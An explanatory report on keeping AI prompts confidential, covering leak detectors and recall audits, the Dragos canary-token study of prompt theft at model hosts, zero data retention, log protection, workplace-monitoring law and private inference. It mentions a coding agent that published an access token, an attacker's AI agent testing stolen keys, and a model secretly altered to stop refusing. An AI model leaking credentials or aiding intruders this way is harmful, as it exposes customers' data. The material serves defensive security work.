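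A probe avoids much of the repeated reading. Alfano and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI built one that keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it with each token. Running it on an extra graphics processor reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agents' work, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. The probe probably had an advantage because it was trained on labels made in the same way as the test labels. The researchers also set it to flag up to 5% of harmless tasks. That rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic, although they had chosen difficult harmless examples.

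Monitoring agents is demanding even for AI companies. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, notes that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its GPT-6 Astra model in external deployment for signs of misalignment, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power.

Grouping reduces the repeated alerts that agents set off. The software can combine alerts that involve the same data, sender and rule, so that a reviewer decides once per group. If the 14,100 alerts in the single-detector example fell into groups of ten on average, review would take about 70 hours instead of 700.

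Grouping alerts also reveals faults in the detector. Kisielewicz and colleagues examined 21 websites individually. Jev escalated no harmless requests from 11 of them, but it escalated 88% of the harmless requests from another, where a program kept sending a stray pair of curly brackets. One correction could remove all of those alerts. But reviewers may learn to dismiss a familiar group and overlook a real leak inside it. An alert that involves new data should therefore start a new group, even if the sender and the rule are the same.

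### Estimating what the detector missed

To estimate how many bad prompts a detector missed, the organisation can take a random sample of the prompts it did not flag and have people read them. If *M* is the number of unflagged prompts and reviewers find *k* bad ones in a sample of *n*, then

estimated recall = caught / (caught + *M* × *k*/*n*).

This works well when bad prompts are common. In the single-detector example with a base rate of 2.9%, the detector misses 4,060 bad prompts, about 0.3% of the 1.35 million it does not flag. The usual formula for the sample needed to estimate a share *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is

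*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

A margin of 0.1 percentage points requires a sample of about 11,500 prompts, which would take 576 hours to read. The organisation could then conclude that its recall was between about 87% and 93%.

When bad prompts are rare, the sample needed becomes impractically large. Reviewers may well find none even if some exist. If a sample of *n* contains no bad prompts, the organisation can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 30,000 prompts, which would take 1,500 hours to read, therefore puts the share below 1 in 10,000. But up to 139 of the nearly 1.39 million unflagged prompts could still be bad. As the detector caught 126, its recall might be as low as 48%.

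To show that recall was at least 90%, the organisation would need a clean sample of about 297,000 prompts, which people would take nearly 15,000 hours to read. A costly detector could read the sample instead and pass on only the prompts it flagged. At a false-positive rate of 1%, people would then have about 3,000 prompts to review, which would take 150 hours. If the detector cost 100 units a prompt, as in the worked cascade, the audit would cost about five times as much as running that cascade for a month, so the organisation might do it once a year. It should use a different model from the one in its cascade, or the audit will repeat the cascade's mistakes. The organisation also has to allow for bad prompts that the audit model misses.

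Sampling more heavily where misses are likely also helps. In the cascade with rare bad prompts, about seven of the 41,600 prompts that the second detector clears are bad, or one in 6,000. Of the 1.36 million that the first detector clears, only about three are bad, or one in 485,000. Reviewers will find misses about 80 times faster in the smaller pool, but they will learn almost nothing about the first detector from it.

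The organisation can test the cheap detector by planting prompts that contain invented confidential data and counting how many the detector catches. If it catches 270 out of 300, its recall on such prompts is between about 87% and 93%. Jev escalated all nine of the attacks in Kisielewicz and colleagues' collection that became public after Jev's release, but so small a test shows only that its recall on such attacks is at least 66%.

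Planted prompts also test detection of only the kinds of leak the tester thought of, and ModernBERT's results show how much worse a detector can do on a kind that is new to it. The insurance company could ask claims staff who have never seen the detection rules to write the test prompts. It could also add a disguised version of every reported leak.

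## What happens to prompts after they are sent or stored

Once the insurance company's scanners let a prompt through, its confidentiality depends on every company that handles it. Encryption protects the prompt while it travels between computers, but each of those companies normally decrypts it before passing it on or answering it.

### Who can read a prompt along the way

The claims assistant might use an open-weight model through a router, a service that accepts requests in one format and sends each to a company that runs the model. The customer can ask for the cheapest or fastest provider, for instance. One router, OpenRouter, offers more than 600 models from over 80 providers (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*).

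| Stop | What happens there | Who can read the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | Software builds the request, often adding company documents | The application's operator |
| Router | Software chooses a provider | The router's operator |
| Reseller | Somebody sells access to a model that another company runs | The seller, who may be a private individual |
| Model host | The model answers | The host's staff, and anyone who breaks into its servers |
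| Stored copies | A company on the route keeps prompts for testing, billing or abuse checks | Anyone who can open the storage |

Customers may not know that some of these companies are involved. In *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, Ofonagoro (2026) reports that a breach at the model host Fireworks AI exposed people's conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking application. Copies of a prompt can also remain on the device that sent it. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' computers, which ran tools such as Claude Code and Codex. A thief with access to a developer's laptop could collect the same kind of log.

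### Two million prompts with fake secrets

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Moore's team at the industrial security company Dragos tested what happens on these routes. Between July and November 2026, the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canary tokens, which are fake secrets or unique web addresses that alert their owner when somebody uses them. Some were working keys to empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and every use of these keys was recorded.

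Each secret appeared in only one prompt, sent to one provider, so anyone who used it must have obtained it from that prompt, directly or through someone else. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that Dragos could match each use to the prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

Different uses are evidence of different things:

| What Dragos observed | What it shows |
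| --- | --- |
| Somebody tried a key or password | Somebody took the secret from the prompt and acted on it |
| A computer opened a link soon after the request | Software read the link, possibly for an automatic security check |
| Somebody opened a link weeks later | Somebody had stored at least the link |

Dragos also traced the routes the requests took. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Error messages revealed more of the chain, because each router wrapped the error it had received from the next company. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

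### Three hosts with intruders

Dragos planted secrets in AI prompts and found attackers stealing data from three model hosts. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the hosts knew until Dragos told them. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the hosts processed real customers' requests alongside the planted prompts, so Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied the customers' requests too.

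In the largest breach, Dragos sent about 200 AWS keys to one host during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker stole every request. Some of the keys were in requests that the host had rejected before a model ran, so Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying traffic where it entered the host's systems. In the other two breaches, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts or replies after answering.

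The attackers tried some keys within hours. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), they searched the accounts for more secrets and tried to add their own users, making tens of thousands of requests to AWS. Secrets from two hosts appeared on the same rented server, so one attacker had apparently breached both. On 1 November this attacker began using ARTEX, the AI agent that later published fake models on Hugging Face, to check which keys still worked.

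### Resellers who kept the prompts

Prompts have also leaked without a break-in. On an open marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers offered low prices, turned on logging and read the prompts they received. One person, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

The same person tested an AWS key that Dragos had sent through a different router. That router had been passing some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers, though its operator has since told Dragos that this has stopped. The marketplace could therefore have received prompts even from customers who had deliberately avoided it.

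### A lab that opened the links

Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the bait prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". This happened even when the prompts went to American hosts that resold the lab's models. Dragos's report does not name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, says Dragos identified it as MiniMax.

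According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax responded on 24 November that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some automatically. MiniMax has turned the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links. It says it found no sign that anyone else had received the prompts or replies it checked.

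One incident is hard to explain as automatic monitoring alone. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy. The Hacker News describes the stored copy as the full prompt. But if the lab was MiniMax, the person could have found the complete link in the security log. The incident proves that somebody stored the link and that staff could see it, but not that anyone kept the rest of the prompt.

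Large American providers also opened links. One was still doing so more than two months after a single request to its search service.

### How the providers responded

Three other companies have disclosed incidents, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarises:

| Company | What happened | Requests affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together AI | A coding agent published a token that opened a private store of prompt samples | Three models, mainly on four days between 24 June and 14 July |
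| Phala | An attacker took over a server running without its full protections and could read requests during processing | One DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing fault sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | No dates given |

Together AI is probably one of Dragos's three hosts. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the stolen samples included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. Phala's dates fit the late October thefts, but Dragos has not confirmed either name.

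On 22 November, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. OpenRouter also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model), in some cases as a precaution. It is adapting Dragos's method for regular use and will require evidence before restoring ZDR status. It says the tests showed no breach of its own systems. Neither company has said whether the three removed providers are the three with intruders.

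Rašić argues that there was no security breach, only providers that broke their promises. That fairly describes the resellers, but Together AI and Phala disclosed real intrusions.

### What canary tokens can miss

A canary token reveals a theft only if somebody uses it. If a thief tries a share *u* of the stolen secrets, chosen at random, and has stolen *n* canaries, the chance of at least one alarm is

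chance of an alarm = 1 − (1 − *u*)*ⁿ*.

A thief who tried 1% of the stolen secrets would have an 87% chance of setting off an alarm if the haul included 200 canaries, but only a 10% chance if it included ten. The method therefore works well against people who steal in bulk and look for keys. It would probably miss a competitor who read the prompts for business plans and ignored the passwords.

A service that set off no alarm may still leak, and the study provides no evidence about services that Dragos did not test. The two million prompts also don't give a general leak rate, because Dragos chose which services to test and when. The positive results are much stronger evidence, because secrets that existed nowhere else reached strangers and several of the companies involved have confirmed at least part of what happened.

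### What zero data retention is worth

A zero data retention (ZDR) setting binds only the company that receives the request, but every later company that handles it can also read the prompt. As Moore points out, the setting also doesn't help when an attacker is already inside and copying prompts as they arrive.

Zero data retention (ZDR) can still prevent thefts from storage. Together AI collected its samples for software testing, and the published token would have been useless if there had been no samples to open. The company has since made ZDR the default for new accounts.

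OpenRouter's customers can restrict requests to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints or exclude providers that may store data. Turning off training is weaker, because it still allows providers that keep prompts without training on them. Dragos advises customers to choose the providers themselves, avoid reseller marketplaces and check that a privacy setting changes the route. The insurance company could buy access directly from the model's developer, so it would have fewer companies to trust.

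An organisation could also include its own canary keys in some prompts. If someone used one and set off an alarm, the organisation would know to replace every real secret it had sent by the same route.

### The company's own inspection logs

Prompt inspection creates another stored copy of each prompt. If the insurance company logs every prompt, a year's log will hold about 216,000 of them, with customers' medical notes, source code and any passwords that staff have pasted in. The log is especially attractive to a thief if the scanner has labelled the sensitive parts.

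In the theft from Together AI, one access token was enough for an outsider to download stored samples of customers' prompts. The samples came from only a subset of the prompts sent in June and July, according to Together AI's *Security event* (2026). TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider then tested secrets found in them.

Each way of protecting a log makes investigations harder:

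| Measure | What a thief could still get | What it costs an investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Store only the detector's results | Users, times and types of data | No text with which to check an alert or find a missed leak |
| Redact prompts before storing them | Anything the detector missed | The names and numbers needed to identify who was affected |
| Delete prompts after 30 days | The latest month | Evidence about leaks discovered later |
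| Require two people to open the text | Nothing, with only one stolen login | Time, especially at night |
| Encrypt the log and keep the key elsewhere | Unreadable text, without the key | Slower searches, and all the evidence if the key is lost |

For the claims handler's prompt about Marta Lindqvist and the Leeds office, a log of detector results would show that the handler had sent a card number, but not whose. A redacted log would hide the card number and probably the name, but it would keep the sentence about closing the office in full because the detector had not recognised it. Redaction therefore removes only the kinds of data that the scanner catches.

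Keeping logs for only a short time can be a problem because leaks often come to light late. Together AI published its notice on 21 November, 150 days after the first of the four main dates. By then, a customer that deleted its logs after 30 or even 90 days could not look up what it had sent on that first date.

The insurance company could solve much of this problem by keeping different records for different periods. It could store only flagged text, encrypted, for 30 days. It could keep for a year the destination of each prompt and a keyed hash of every secret and customer number the scanner found. After a notice like Together AI's, staff could hash the company's current keys and search for matches without storing any of the keys in readable form. The search would still miss secrets the scanner had not detected.

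Technical logs need the same care. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intrusion on 8 November that exposed two customers' access keys because they appeared in logs.

### What employers may monitor

Prompts can reveal a lot about the employees who write them. An employee may ask a chatbot about an illness, a dispute with a manager or how to join a union. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers this text as well as customers' details.

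An employer usually relies on its legitimate interest in security to justify monitoring, since employees can rarely refuse consent freely. The monitoring must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the purpose reasonably well, and proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the intrusion. The employer must tell staff what data it collects, why, and how long it keeps it. Systematic monitoring often requires a written risk assessment before it starts. Employees can ask for a copy of their own data, which may include logged prompts.

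These duties still apply when an employer bans private use. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an employee whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. He knew the company banned private use, but it had not told him in advance about the extent of its monitoring or that it might read the content of his messages.

In Germany, a works council, elected by the employees, must agree to technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act refers to systems "intended" for monitoring, but the courts apply it to any system that can be used that way, which clearly includes a prompt scanner that records who sent what. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides.

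Inspecting employees' prompts can give a works council a co-determination right it would not otherwise have. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, partly because the employer could not see how they used it. A company that began inspecting those prompts could no longer rely on that argument.

An agreement with the council might limit access to named security staff and forbid managers from using the logs to judge performance, but it cannot authorise monitoring that the GDPR forbids, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024. German courts have also excluded evidence from excessive monitoring. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer use evidence from software that logged every keystroke, because the employer had installed it without a specific suspicion against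 the employee.

American employers have much more freedom. Federal wiretap law restricts the interception of messages but allows it with consent, which employers commonly obtain through a written policy. No general federal law requires employers to show that monitoring is necessary or proportionate. Some states add duties. New York requires written notice when an employee is hired, and California gives employees of larger companies rights over their personal data. A multinational might therefore be able to switch on the same scanner in New York after giving notice, but need months of negotiation before using it in Cologne.

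### Whether to inspect every prompt

The main argument for inspecting every prompt is that checking only a sample misses most leaks. Automatic inspection does not require anyone to read the prompt. A scanner can hold the text in memory, check it for a card number, and discard it at once if it finds nothing.

False alarms expose innocent people's writing to reviewers. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 10,000 was bad, reviewers using a single detector would read about 111 harmless prompts for every real leak. The cascade reduced the number to about three, so better detection also improves privacy. Staff who feel watched may move to personal phones, where the company cannot choose the provider.

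These arguments support automatically checking all prompts for easily defined items, such as keys and card numbers, and warning the user or redacting the item before the prompt is sent. They do not justify storing every prompt or letting managers browse them. Detectors are less accurate for vague categories such as business plans, so the company has a stronger case for limiting that inspection to teams that handle such plans.

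### Running the model in-house

A prompt to a model on the company's own computers never reaches a router or an outside host. Ollama and llama.cpp can run open models locally for free, although Ollama also offers a cloud mode that sends prompts out. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $6,950. Over three years at 18,000 prompts a month, the machine would cost about one cent per prompt, excluding electricity, staff and a spare machine. One machine might be too slow when the whole claims department uses it.

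Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for the most sensitive work. The insurance company could follow that advice by processing medical notes locally and sending general questions to a commercial model. It would still have to check the local model's files and protect its own logs. Staff might also read prompts they should not see.

### Hardware-protected inference

Private inference tries to keep prompts secret from the company that runs the model. It uses processors with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's operator cannot normally read. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how a user can check it:

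1. The host publishes its source code and a fingerprint of the finished program.
2. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code running in the protected area.
3. The user's software compares the certificate with the published fingerprint before sending anything.
4. If they match, it sends an encrypted prompt that only the protected code can read.

Public logs can keep the certificates so that an auditor can later check what ran on a given day. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, and Anthropic has published a design.

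The attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is free of flaws. In the November intrusion at NEAR AI, the attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the program that ran the models inside the protected area. The attacker could then have watched requests as that server processed them, including those sent in confidential mode. An attacker also broke into Phala, another specialist in private inference, through a server that lacked the full protections. According to Miller, such providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. Two intrusions within weeks are a poor record for so small a share, but they are too few to compare these providers' security with that of ordinary hosts.

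An intruder may also change the model. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that somebody replaced one of the host's models for two days with a copy altered to stop refusing harmful requests. On one test, refusals fell from 98 out of 100 to one, but scores on ordinary tasks did not change, so most customers would not have noticed the swap. Prime Intellect found no evidence that the intruder recorded prompts. An attestation would reveal such a swap only if it covered the weights as well as the code.

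Private inference still protects against a curious employee at the host, or a reseller that logs traffic it cannot decrypt. It also prevents the insurance company's gateway from reading prompts that the user's device has encrypted. The company would have to inspect prompts on the device, or let the gateway encrypt them and protect the readable text until then.
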